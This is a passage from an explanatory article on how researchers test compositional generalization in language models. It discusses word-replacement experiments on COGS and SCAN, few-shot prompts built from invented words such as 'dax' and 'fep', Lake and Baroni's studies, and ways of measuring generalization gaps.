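A copy of the Marian model without pretraining scored 62.7%. The pretrained Marian model had learned only to translate German into French, so it is very unlikely to have read many English sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. Yet it scored as well as T5. A model therefore doesn't need exposure to English words in the withheld positions to score 83%, and pretraining must contribute something more general.

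English words must have been unfamiliar to the Marian model, but all about equally so. This suggests that a restricted word may be hard for a model mainly when it differs in familiarity from the words around it. Replacing every noun and verb in COGS with invented words could test this idea. Kim and colleagues replaced only the restricted words, and Orhan replaced none.

### Is control during fine-tuning enough?

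A defender of the original benchmark could say that none of this matters, because ordinary text seldom includes the logical forms that COGS uses as outputs. On this view, it is enough to keep "hedgehog" from appearing as an object in the fine-tuning data, where the model learns the task.

Kim and colleagues reply that this changes the question. Controlling only the fine-tuning data tests whether a model can adapt to a new task when certain words appear in different positions in training and test. COGS was meant to test whether knowing what "X saw Y" means is enough to understand "Y saw X" without ever having encountered it. They argue that nobody can test this with a model that has already had explicit evidence about "Y saw X", even if the evidence is only that the sentence occurs in ordinary text.

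This argument of principle is sound if the aim is to test the strict version of compositional generalization. Kim and colleagues add that their experiments check whether exposure makes a difference in practice. That part of the reply is weaker. Familiarity with a word clearly helps, but the control set results show no sign that T5 needed to have seen the particular combinations that COGS withholds.

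### The same replacement on other datasets

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with strings on COGS and extended it to the version of SCAN that withholds "turn left" from longer commands and to GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography that a model must turn into database queries. They tested the pretrained models T5 and BART, and networks without pretraining. Each cell gives percent accuracy with the original words, then with strings of alternating consonants and vowels, then with random strings.

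| Test | T5 | BART | Transformer without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 82.9 / 50.0 / 48.0 | 78.6 / 44.5 / 33.5 | 56.1 / 57.6 / 56.6 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 70.3 / 20.0 / 17.7 | 63.1 / 37.7 / 23.9 | 64.8 / 60.4 / 61.9 |
| GeoQuery, high compound divergence | 54.1 / 43.3 / 43.1 | 48.2 / 40.8 / 41.4 | 37.9 / 37.5 / 37.6 |
| GeoQuery, random split | 92.5 / 89.4 / 88.8 | 89.2 / 84.2 / 79.9 | 82.3 / 80.5 / 82.7 |

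The pretrained models lost accuracy in every test, while the accuracy of the Transformer without pretraining barely changed, since the original words were as new to it as the strings. With strings, it was more accurate than both pretrained models on COGS. T5's accuracy on COGS fell about twice as much as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the two groups trained it differently.

Sun and colleagues report no counterpart to Test-Lex, so their COGS and SCAN results do not establish whether the pretrained models struggled with the invented words themselves or with recombining them. GeoQuery allows a rough comparison because the researchers also replaced words in a random split, which requires less composition. T5 lost 3 to 4 points on the random split and 11 on the split with high compound divergence, which suggests that the words' unfamiliarity was not its only problem. But the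 high-divergence split has only 440 training examples, compared with 600 for the random split, so the model had less opportunity to learn the new words. BART lost about the same amount on both splits.

### Benchmarks that disagree about models

Sun and colleagues' main question was whether tests of compositional generalization agree on which models are better. They ran six types of model on 18 splits of four datasets. For every pair of splits they calculated concurrence, which is the correlation between the models' scores on the two. They used Kendall's τ, which compares rankings:

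τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 if two splits rank the models identically and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. It averaged 0.22 over the 153 pairs of splits, which corresponds to agreement on the order of about 61% of model pairs. Only 10 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high concurrence. Random variation between training runs explains only part of the disagreement, because repeated runs on the same split had an average concurrence of 0.76.

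BART illustrates the disagreement. It came second on COGS, with 78.6% to T5's 82.9%, but scored only 0.4% on the SCAN split that withholds "jump", where T5 scored 95.0%. Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed with each other much better (0.54) than splits of the two program-generated datasets (0.22). Splits made by the same method on different datasets also agreed only weakly, with an average of 0.32.

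Replacing words changed the ranking again. Concurrence between the original test and its altered versions was about 0.6 for COGS and below 0.3 for SCAN. Sun and colleagues conclude that controlling the words can make benchmarks more consistent, but the evidence is slight. Average concurrence among the splits they altered fell from 0.49 to 0.41. It rose only when they left out SCAN, from 0.63 to 0.66.

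The individual τ values are imprecise because, with only six types of model, one change in the ranking alters τ considerably. Still, the low average is a reason not to treat success on any single test as a measure of general ability. This includes tests made of invented words, because removing earlier exposure does not make the task representative.

### Unfamiliar words in newer models

Newer models seem to have less trouble with unfamiliar words, at least when they do not have to write them. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested seven pretrained models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4, on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The test has 67,000 pairs with common words and another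 67,000 with very rare words, which occur about once in 6 million to 63 million words.

Rare words made sentences much less probable but reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The design somewhat resembles Test-Lex because both sentences in a pair contain rare words, so comparing them largely cancels out the effect of unfamiliar vocabulary. However, these were real words that may have appeared many times in the pretraining data, and the test did not withhold any combinations.

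The form of an invented word can affect a model's accuracy. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on logic problems written with made-up words. The models did about as well with a new set of made-up words, but their accuracy dropped sharply when symbols such as "x2435" replaced the words. With the symbols, the largest model scored 87% after training designed to help it learn from examples and 58% after ordinary fine-tuning.

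White and Arase found the largest losses where a model needs information about the particular word. "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical and the version with "lolled" is not, because "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not. A model can have learned this about "lug" from its pretraining data, however rare the word is, but it can't have learned it about an invented word such as "dax". The examples that introduce an invented word therefore have to supply everything about it that the test requires.

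## The few-shot prompt as a small training set

The third premise of the argument for prompts is that the experimenter controls what a model has seen of concepts introduced in the prompt. The experimenter can therefore build a compositional split inside the prompt, with the worked examples as the training set and the query as the test set. Russin and colleagues explain how to recreate a SCAN split this way, by prompting a pretrained model with a few SCAN examples that leave out the composed "jump" commands. But SCAN uses familiar English words, so a stricter version needs invented ones.

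### Building a prompt

The prompt below has three colour words and one word for repetition. It is a simplified version of a task that Lake and Baroni gave to people and neural networks.

- dax → RED
- wif → GREEN
- lug → BLUE
- dax fep → RED RED RED
- wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN
- lug fep → ?

The first three lines introduce the colour words. The next two show "fep" after two of those words, which is enough to suggest that "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times. The last line is the query, and the right answer is BLUE BLUE BLUE.

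Anyone can check this prompt against the set definition of compositional generalization. The examples contain "lug" and "fep" but not "lug fep", and two of them show how a colour word combines with "fep".

The experimenter also sets how often each word appears and in which positions. In this prompt, "dax" and "wif" appear twice but "lug" only once, so an error on "lug fep" might just mean that one example of "lug" was too few. Repeating the third line removes the difference.

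In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) used this kind of control to adapt classic artificial-language experiments for two OpenAI models. In one experiment, the models saw 24 sentences, each with two marker words and two content words. One version used two markers and twelve content words, so each marker appeared 24 times on average and each content word four times. The other used four markers and six content words, which appeared on average 12 and 8 times each. Markers were therefore six times as frequent as content words in the first version and one and a half times as frequent in the second, while the number and length of the sentences stayed the same.

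### Reassigning words and combinations

In COGS, "hedgehog" is withheld as an object every time anyone runs the test. If a model does badly on it, the cause could be the missing combination or something about the word "hedgehog". An experimenter who uses prompts can separate the two by rotating the words:

| Prompt | Shown with "fep" | Withheld from "fep" |
|---|---|---|
| A | dax, wif | lug |
| B | dax, lug | wif |
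| C | wif, lug | dax |

Each combination now appears in two prompts and is withheld from one. "Lug" might be hard for a model because it is also an English verb, but it would be equally hard in both conditions, so this could not cause a difference between their averages.

The experimenter can reassign meanings too. "Lug" can mean BLUE in one prompt and RED in the next, or become the word for repetition. An association the model learned in pretraining may then help in one prompt, but not consistently. Lake and Baroni randomized their task this way for every participant, drawing seven words from a list of nine and four colours from a list of six. This allows about 65 million versions of the task, with no need to repeat pretraining.

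Reassignment balances out the properties of words but not of the roles they fill. If the withheld role appears less often than the others, whichever word fills it will also appear less often. Lake and Baroni's task has this weakness, because its withheld colour word appears in one of the 14 examples, while the other three appear in six, eight and nine.

Reassignment also leaves the rules unchanged, so "fep", or whichever word replaces it, triples a colour in every version. To vary the rules, experimenters have to write new ones. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) did this in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, testing 166 people on eight sets of rules.

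### The conditions a test needs

The COGS experiments showed why a test with invented words needs a control. Suppose we add one more example to the prompt, "dax fep wif → RED RED RED GREEN", which shows how a phrase continues after "fep". We can then ask four kinds of question:

| Condition | Query | Right answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a single word | lug | BLUE | Whether the model has picked up the word |
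| New query of a shown type | wif fep dax | GREEN GREEN GREEN RED | Whether it can use "fep" in a new phrase |
| Withheld combination | lug fep dax | BLUE BLUE BLUE RED | Whether it can use "fep" with a new word |
| Familiar words | blue thrice red | BLUE BLUE BLUE RED | Whether it can do the task in English |

The important comparison is between "wif fep dax" and "lug fep dax". Both are new to the model and have the same length and structure, but the examples show "fep" after "wif" and never after "lug". "Wif fep dax" is the control, as Test-Lex was for COGS. For the condition with familiar words, the experimenter rewrites the whole prompt with "red", "green", "blue" and "thrice". If the model also fails there, the task itself is too hard or the format is confusing. Success there does not demonstrate compositional generalization, since the model knows these words from pretraining.

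*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests a shown and a withheld condition, using coloured shapes on a 10 × 10 grid instead of words. Three features of an object each signal a change. For instance, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and objects that share the grid with a certain grey object might grow upward. In the withheld condition, the prompt has twelve examples in which one or two of these changes occur, and the query requires all three at once. In the shown condition, the prompt has three examples of all three changes together, and the query requires the same changes on a new grid. The researchers generated 100,000 such tasks, each with its own assignment of changes to features.

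OpenAI's o3-mini solved 64.0% of the queries in the shown condition and 0.5% in the withheld condition. Besides omitting the triple change, the withheld condition requires a model to work out three separate rules from twelve partial examples, whereas in the shown condition it can copy the full change from three examples. In over 30% of its errors, o3-mini made just one of the three changes, which suggests that it had learned some of the rules. Adding queries about single changes to the same prompts would measure this directly.

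### Absolute and relative gaps

The generalization gaps reported for COGS were absolute gaps: accuracy on shown types minus accuracy on withheld ones. The relative gap expresses this difference as a share of the accuracy on shown types:

relative gap = (A_shown − A_withheld) / A_shown

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 200 queries in each condition and gets 90% of the shown types and 72% of the withheld combinations right. The absolute gap is 18 percentage points, and the relative gap is 18/90, or 20%. The model loses a fifth of its accuracy when it has to recombine. With this many queries, the 95% margin of error for the absolute gap is

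1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 200) ≈ 0.075

The gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 10.5 to 25.5 points.

This calculation treats every answer as independent, but queries that share a prompt also share its examples, and a model that misinterprets "fep" once will probably get all of them wrong. If each condition used ten separate prompts with 20 queries each, and answers within a prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow from 7.5 to about 13 points. It is better to use many prompts with few queries each, and to put shown and withheld queries in the same prompts so that a bad prompt affects both.

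*On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* measures the relative gap on existing datasets. The researchers drew the prompt's examples and the query from the two sides of a compositional split, in all four arrangements. They compared the average result for the two arrangements where examples and query came from the same side with the average for the two where they came from different sides. Each side supplies the queries equally often in both averages, so any difference in difficulty between the sides cancels out.

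They also chose examples that covered as many of the query's parts as possible. For CFQ, one example from the other side covered 54% of the parts, while ten examples covered all. A test with one example per prompt would therefore not have met the coverage condition, and its gap would have reflected missing parts as well as missing combinations.

Absolute and relative gaps can give different impressions of the same results. On Mondorf and colleagues' task, GPT-4o fell from 22.3% to 1.0%, an absolute gap of 21 points, compared with 64 points for o3-mini. GPT-4o's gap is a third as large only because its starting score was lower. The relative gaps, 96% for GPT-4o and 99% for o3-mini, correctly indicate that both models failed almost completely.

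The relative gap is unreliable when accuracy is low. A model that gets 8 of 200 shown queries right and 4 of 200 withheld ones has a relative gap of 50%, but a few lucky guesses could change that figure greatly. Models with equal relative gaps can also differ widely in ability. In the study of in-context learning, two versions of OpenAI's Codex had similar relative gaps on SCAN, but when examples and query came from different sides, one was right about 16% of the time and the other about 2%. A report of either gap should therefore include both accuracies.

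### Lake and Baroni's experiment

The best-known test of this design began as a study of people. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught an invented language to participants recruited online, and Lake and Baroni compared the results with those of neural networks in 2023. The language has four colour words, "dax" (RED), "wif" (GREEN), "lug" (BLUE) and "zup" (YELLOW), and three words that act on them:

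- "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times.
- "Blicket" places the colour that follows it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

Participants studied 14 examples: the four colour words, two examples of each function and four longer phrases that combine functions. They then answered ten queries, all containing "zup", which the examples show only on its own. One of the hardest was "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". "Kiki" applies last, so the part after it comes first in the answer. "Dax fep" gives RED RED RED and "zup blicket wif" gives YELLOW GREEN YELLOW, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. No example combined three functions or had an answer this long.

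The researchers tried to ensure that errors reflected generalization and not memory or inattention. Participants learned the functions one at a time, with feedback, before they saw all the examples together, and the examples stayed on the screen during the test. They could choose from six colours, two of which had no word, so they could not find a meaning by elimination. Some questions repeated an example, and the researchers excluded five of the 30 participants for missing two or more of these. They dropped another 13% of the data because participants had not mastered the examples.

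The remaining participants answered 80.7% of the queries correctly, and 72.5% of those whose answers were longer than any in the examples. A random guess at a two-colour answer would be right 2.8% of the time. With no one excluded, accuracy was 72.0%, so the usual figure of about 80% is for people who were paying attention and had learned the examples.

Many of the errors followed a pattern. In 24.4% of them, participants translated each word into exactly one colour, as if "fep" were a colour word too. In 23.3% of the errors on queries with "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words instead of reversing them. Lake and colleagues note that such preferences are common in natural languages and probably help people learn.

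The repeated examples test recall, but every query includes "zup", so the test has no new queries of a type shown in the examples. The 80.7% score therefore can't be turned into a generalization gap. Some participants may have been unable to use "kiki" even with words they had already seen it with.

### A trained network and GPT-4

Lake and Baroni trained a small Transformer, with 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 tasks of this kind, each with its own randomly generated rules. This is called meta-learning, because practice on many tasks teaches the network how to learn a new one. Each input contained a task's examples and one query, and a fifth of the training answers imitated the typical human errors. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could learn the new language only from the examples in its input, as a language model does with a few-shot prompt.

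Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times, and it averaged 92.9% on the task given to people. The best run got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right, close to the human figure. A network of the same design, trained on the 14 examples in the ordinary way by adjusting its weights, got no queries right in any of ten runs.

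The network had never encountered these rules as a set, but it had practised on 100,000 similar tasks. Russin and colleagues describe this as two kinds of generalization at once, because the query is a new kind of combination relative to the examples in the input, while the whole task is a familiar kind relative to the network's training. The network also learned 26 individual rules that had not occurred in its training, with over 99% accuracy. But the method taught networks to generalize only in ways that resembled the practice tasks. When Lake and Baroni applied it to SCAN and COGS, the networks got nothing right on longer commands or new sentence structures.

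For comparison, Lake and Baroni gave the human task to GPT-4, which had just come out. The table gives its average accuracy over ten random assignments of words and colours, and the standard deviation across those assignments.

| Format of the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All ten queries together, shortest answers first | 58.0 | 14.0 |
| One query per prompt, examples with shortest answers first | 39.0 | 3.2 |
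| All ten queries together, random order | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| Five other solved tasks first (best result) | 33.0 | 17.7 |

These scores do not show what current models can do, but the differences between them matter for the third premise. The best and worst formats gave GPT-4 the same 14 examples and withheld the same combinations, yet its accuracy differed by 44 points. Part of this gap may arise because sorting the queries by answer length reveals information about those lengths. The experimenter's choice of which combinations to include in a prompt does not determine how well a model uses them. Experimenters therefore need to randomize the order of the examples as well as the words, and a low score in one format is weak evidence of inability.

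The comparison with people is also uneven, because people learned the functions in stages with feedback, while GPT-4 got everything at once, in prompts that did not ask it to reason step by step.

### When the examples fit several rules

The examples in a prompt, like those in a training set, can fit several rules, so an unexpected answer may still be reasonable. Suppose a prompt gives the colour words and only one example with "fep", "dax fep → RED RED RED". "Fep" could triple the preceding colour, or it could mean two red circles, in which case "lug fep" is BLUE RED RED. Adding the example "wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN" rules out the second meaning. But "fep" could still repeat a colour once for each letter of the word before it, because "dax" and "wif" both have three letters. One participant followed a similar rule, using one circle per letter, when Lake and Baroni asked people to guess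 the meanings of invented words without any examples.

A Bayesian model of learning treats the learner as weighing all the rules that fit. The probability of an answer is

P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | rule) × P(rule | examples)

where the sum runs over every rule the learner considers. Suppose a learner initially gives the tripling rule a probability of 50%, the "two red circles" rule 40% and the letter-counting rule 10%. "Dax fep" fits all three, so these numbers do not change, and the learner expects "lug fep" to be BLUE BLUE BLUE with a probability of 60%. "Wif fep" eliminates the second rule, and the other two rise to 83% and 17%. They agree about "lug fep", so the learner is now certain of the answer without being certain of the rule. They would disagree about a longer colour word such as "blicket", which would get three circles under one rule and seven under the other.

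The initial probabilities represent the learner's inductive bias, which may differ from what the experimenter expects. In another experiment, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang used data from a game in which people see a few numbers from a hidden program and judge which others it might produce. Given 66 and 78, a standard Bayesian model assigned a probability of 53% to multiples of 6 and 5% to even numbers. People found multiples of 6 much less compelling. A network trained to imitate the Bayesian model and then fine-tuned on human answers gave even numbers a weight of 46%. Both rules fit the two numbers, so an answer key based on multiples of 6 would mark many sensible answers wrong.

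The same method suggests that people's errors in the invented language are also not purely random. After fine-tuning on answers from the eight new sets of rules, the network predicted the original participants' responses better than before, and slightly better than the 2023 network, whose error patterns Lake and Baroni had designed by hand. The match is imperfect, since one-to-one translations made up 44.4% of the new network's errors and 24.4% of people's.

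The 2019 study measured people's preferences directly by giving 22 participants problems with no single correct answer. When "dax" meant RED and the only available colours were red and blue, 18 participants answered that "zup" was a single BLUE. Participants were less inclined to choose a new meaning when more colours were available or when other examples had already given two words the same meaning. When every colour already had a word, they had to either reuse a colour or give the new word a more complex meaning, and their responses split evenly. Counting only one of these choices as correct would have given them a score of 50%, even though neither choice was a mistake.

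To limit this problem, experimenters can list plausible alternative rules in advance and add examples that exclude them, such as one with a colour word of more than three letters. They can also ask only queries on which the remaining rules agree, or give people the same prompt to find out which answers they consider natural. When scoring a model, they can separate answers that contradict the examples from those that follow a different but consistent rule. For example, answering "lug fep" with BLUE RED RED contradicts the examples if the prompt includes "wif fep", but follows a consistent rule if "dax fep" is the only example with "fep".

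All of this still leaves one alternative, which is that "fep" might triple only the colours it has already appeared with and do something else to the rest. Only the example "lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE" could rule this out for "lug", and including it would give away the answer. A test of compositional generalization therefore always assumes that the learner ought to prefer the general rule. The dispute over which COGS tasks are fair depended on the same assumption, but the alternatives that the examples leave open are easier to see in a prompt of a few lines.

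## How models perform on new concepts given in the prompt

Researchers have used few-shot prompts to test compositional generalization in language models since at least 2022, but few of their prompts meet every condition for a controlled test. Some use familiar words, some include the combination being tested, and some leave it unclear whether the model learned the new words, so a low score can mean either that the model could not combine the new words or that it never learned them.

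The scores also go out of date quickly. The newest general-purpose models tested in the studies that withhold combinations are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, so none of these scores are for the models of late 2026.

### Early tests with familiar words

*On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* compared OpenAI's Codex models with three families of openly available models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. Only Codex got more than 1% right on CFQ or SCAN, so the comparison across sizes depends on GeoQuery, the set of questions about US geography. On that set, larger models generally had smaller relative gaps, and models trained on code did best.

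These prompts had a proper control, because the researchers also measured accuracy on combinations like those in the examples. But the words were ordinary English, and the answers were database queries of a kind common in code. The larger models may have combined parts better, or they may have remembered more about such queries from pretraining. The researchers suggest that knowledge of programming languages helped.

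An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, proposed that the examples in these prompts must leave out the tested combination but contain every word in the query. They adapted COGS to this format, with ten examples per prompt and 4,785 test sentences, and tested six OpenAI models. The table gives percent accuracy for the best of these, code-davinci-002, and for the much smaller GPT-2 Large, which they fine-tuned on the whole COGS training set.

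| Withheld combination | Examples cover the words | Examples also have similar structures | Fine-tuned GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in a new role | 92.2 | 99.8 | 93.6 |
| Verb in a new sentence pattern | 77.1 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Modified subject | 60.8 | 65.3 | 14.0 |
| Longer chain of clauses | 62.1 | 87.0 | 5.4 |
| Deeper nesting of phrases | 12.3 | 26.0 | 0.0 |

The choice of examples mattered even more for an older model, davinci. It put nouns in new roles correctly 69.4% of the time when the examples only covered the words, and 97.5% of the time when the examples also had structures similar to the query's.

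This improvement probably has two causes. The principles require a prompt to cover the words in a query, though not the rules for combining them, and randomly chosen examples could leave some of those words out. Similar examples also make the query less novel. A model that has seen "A girl drew the boy" and "shark" has to do little more than swap one noun to translate "The shark drew a boy".

Pretraining on English did not make up for sentence structures missing from the prompt. One prompt included sentences such as "A cat offered the rose to a professor" but none with the pattern of "Matthew shipped the professor a chair". When code-davinci-002 translated the sentence about Matthew, it reversed the roles of the professor and the chair. It translated the sentence correctly when the prompt included other sentences with that pattern.

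*BDH-CQ* (2026) found a similar dependence on coverage in a model that reasons by repeating internal computations. The model consistently applied mappings that appeared only in its input. But when the examples of an ordering task were all shorter than length 8, it got all 24 sequences of length 8 wrong.

### Replacing the words in the answers

An and colleagues also replaced every word in the logical forms with random letters, so that "cat" translated to MXR instead of CAT. Average accuracy fell by roughly 30 percentage points or more in the three models they tested. The researchers conclude that models have difficulty recombining fictional words.

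The change also made the words harder to learn. In the original version, a model can get CAT by capitalizing "cat". In the altered version, it has to work out what each string means by comparing sentences with their translations, and some words occur in only one example. The researchers did not test the fictional words in combinations that the prompt had shown, so we can't tell how much of the drop in performance came from the difficulty of learning the words.

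Still, one of their published errors looks like a failure to combine. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed," code-davinci-002 produced the right strings for "screamed", "baby", "on" and "tray", although "tray" occurred only once in the examples. It left out "in the house", which occurred five times. With ordinary words and otherwise identical examples, it translated the sentence correctly. The new words lowered accuracy even when the researchers checked only the brackets and commas, so the new words disrupted the structure of the answers too.

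In An and colleagues' main experiment, ordering the examples in three different ways changed average accuracy by at most 1.5 points. They suggest that order matters less when the examples are well chosen. By contrast, GPT-4's score on Lake and Baroni's task varied by 44 points depending on the format of the prompt.

### Invented words for directions

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn invented words for directions. Each problem describes where objects are on a grid, with one sentence per pair of objects, and ends with a question about where one object is relative to another. The answer is one of eight directions, such as "left" or "upper-right", so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time. The number of steps is the number of sentences a model must link to find the answer. Every prompt contained five solved problems. The table gives percent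 accuracy.

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented words | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 83 | 38 |
| 5 | 29 | 14 | 65 | 34 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 52 | 26 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on two-step problems, and McPheat and colleagues conclude that it cannot systematically understand and compose the new words. But GPT-4o also got 63% of the one-step problems wrong, and these require almost no composition, since they state a direction in an invented word and ask for the same direction in English. It had therefore not learned the vocabulary, so its two-step score is weak evidence about whether it could have combined words it knew.

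The prompt may partly explain the poor performance. It gives each example story in the invented language and then in English, without translating any word directly, so the model has to match the sentences and infer what each word means. The vocabulary also has two words for each basic direction, such as "writent" and "voure" for "right".

Three of the 25 sentence pairs contradict the rest. "Voure" means "right" in five pairs, but in a sixth it corresponds to the 6 o'clock position, which is below. "Meanion unclust" should mean "lower left", but the English version has "over". "Picited" means "above" in one pair and "directly north east" in another. A careful reader could still work out most of the vocabulary, but a model that treated every example as correct could not assign a consistent meaning to some of the words.

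The results for o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, also suggest that the main difficulty was learning the words. With invented words, it kept about half of its English accuracy at every length (52% at one step, 46% at two, 52% at five and 50% at ten). If the new words had made combining harder, this share should have fallen as the number of steps grew. The model may have worked out the vocabulary in some attempts and not in others, although the researchers ran this condition only once.

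When McPheat and colleagues gave the objects invented names, both models did about as well as before, so unfamiliar strings were not a problem in themselves. A model can keep track of an object without learning anything about its name, but it has to learn what a direction word means.

Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of a failure to combine, though its problems were in ordinary English. They had models translate each sentence into a formal statement and let a separate program work out the answer. GPT-4o solved about 90% of ten-step problems this way, compared with 21% when it answered by itself, so it could evidently read the sentences but not reliably link ten of them.

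### Rules shown separately

In Mondorf and colleagues' grid puzzles, o3-mini almost never produced a triple change when the examples showed only single and paired changes. It still got more than a third of the queries wrong when the examples showed the full triple change, so some of its trouble may have been with the grids themselves.

The researchers also tested models that others had fine-tuned on similar puzzles, and these had much less trouble with the grids. They also tried test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on the examples in the test prompts before it answers. Finally, they used Lake and Baroni's method to train a small network with 5.7 million weights on tens of thousands of such tasks. The table gives percent accuracy.

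| Model | Shown triple change | Withheld triple change | Withheld, after test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on puzzles | 85.9 | 0.9 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on puzzles | 95.7 | 0.7 | 78.2 |
| Small network trained on similar tasks | 99.9 | 78.3 | not tested |

The Mistral model got almost all triple changes right when the prompt showed three examples, which shows that it could carry them out. In the withheld condition, its most common error was to make only one of the three changes, so it had learned at least some of the rules but did not apply them together. This is some of the strongest evidence for a failure to combine rules, though it does not establish that the model had learned all three.

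The prompts contained enough information to solve many of the puzzles. The same Mistral model solved 78.2% after further training on the examples, and the small network did equally well with its weights fixed, even though its training had not included the combinations of changes in its test. So the general-purpose models failed at least partly because they lacked practice at this kind of task or a tendency to read the examples in the intended way.

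Without examples of paired changes, the small network's average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 21.0%, but it fell only to 75.3% without the single changes. Mondorf and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the difficulty of combining three rules at once. The pairs may also supply information that single changes lack, such as the order in which to apply the changes. Growing an object to the left and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first, so if only the pairs show the order, a prompt with single changes alone would not determine the right answer.

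### When examples of the parts make things worse

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve openly available models examples of two simple tasks and of the two tasks combined. In one pair of tasks, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". The prompt includes "* Dry Lie" becoming "Wet Stand" and "Sad Less #" becoming "Less Sad". The query "* Rich Humble #" requires both operations, so the correct answer is "Proud Poor".

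Adding examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but adding examples of the simple tasks generally reduced it. Llama-13B's accuracy on combined queries, averaged over the tasks, fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the operations, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seem to have matched the query to one type of example instead of treating the two symbols as separate instructions.

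These errors are failures to combine, because a model that correctly replaces both words with their opposites has learned what the asterisk means. But most of the prompts do not test compositional generalization in the strict sense, since they include examples with both symbols and only the words in the query are new. If a model does poorly even after seeing the combination, withholding it would probably make the task harder.

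Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose a task has T steps and each step uses one skill from a set H. A learner that treats the combined task as a single unit can, with probability at least 1 − δ, keep its error rate on new queries below

(T ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k

where k is the number of combined examples. If the learner knows which step each simple example belongs to, the number of examples it needs for each step is instead proportional to

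ln|H| + ln(T/δ)

With 100 possible skills and δ = 0.05, going from two steps to four raises the first requirement by 75% and the second by 8%. Examples of the parts are therefore very useful to a learner that can match them to steps, but they can mislead a learner that can't. The result shows that suitable learning rules exist, but it doesn't show that language models use them.

### Meanings that models encode but cannot use

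Learning a new concept from a prompt may involve more than one ability. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on how models represent concepts from their input, gave models sequences of ordinary words. Each word stood for a square on a hidden grid, and consecutive words stood for neighbouring squares. As the sequence grew longer, the models' internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use what they have encoded in this way. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a word that was not in those examples. This resembles the query "lug fep", because the prompt introduces the word and the rule but never shows them together.

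The sequence contains enough information to reconstruct the grid. A 5 × 5 grid has 40 pairs of neighbouring squares, so a random walk of 1,500 words crosses between each pair more than 30 times on average. The examples of the rule show which way is down, which can't be worked out from the walk alone.

Four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, did poorly on most versions of the task. Their best results were about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid. For the rule that moves one square, this is not much better than the 33% a model would get by naming a random neighbour. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

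Lepori and colleagues then gave the models each word's position directly and left the rest of the task the same. Some of the open models got over 75% right on the 4 × 4 grid, and both Gemini models had perfect or near-perfect scores. The Gemini models could therefore learn the rule from examples and apply it to a new word, and their difficulty was in getting usable positions from the sequence.

Measurements of the open models' internal representations confirmed that the models had encoded the grid. But the representations of the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than in the sequence. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that the information is present but does not help the model respond. Showing that a model has encoded a new concept therefore does not establish that the model can use it in combinations.

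The Gemini models' internal representations are not public, so the researchers asked the models to describe the structure instead. The models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the scoring did not require them to place the words correctly. Telling the models in advance that the words formed a grid improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

### Learning words and recognizing their class

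In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models that accept images often needed only one example to use an invented name for an object, and to some extent they also used it for altered versions of the object. They used the new name most often for unfamiliar objects and least often for familiar ones that already had a name.

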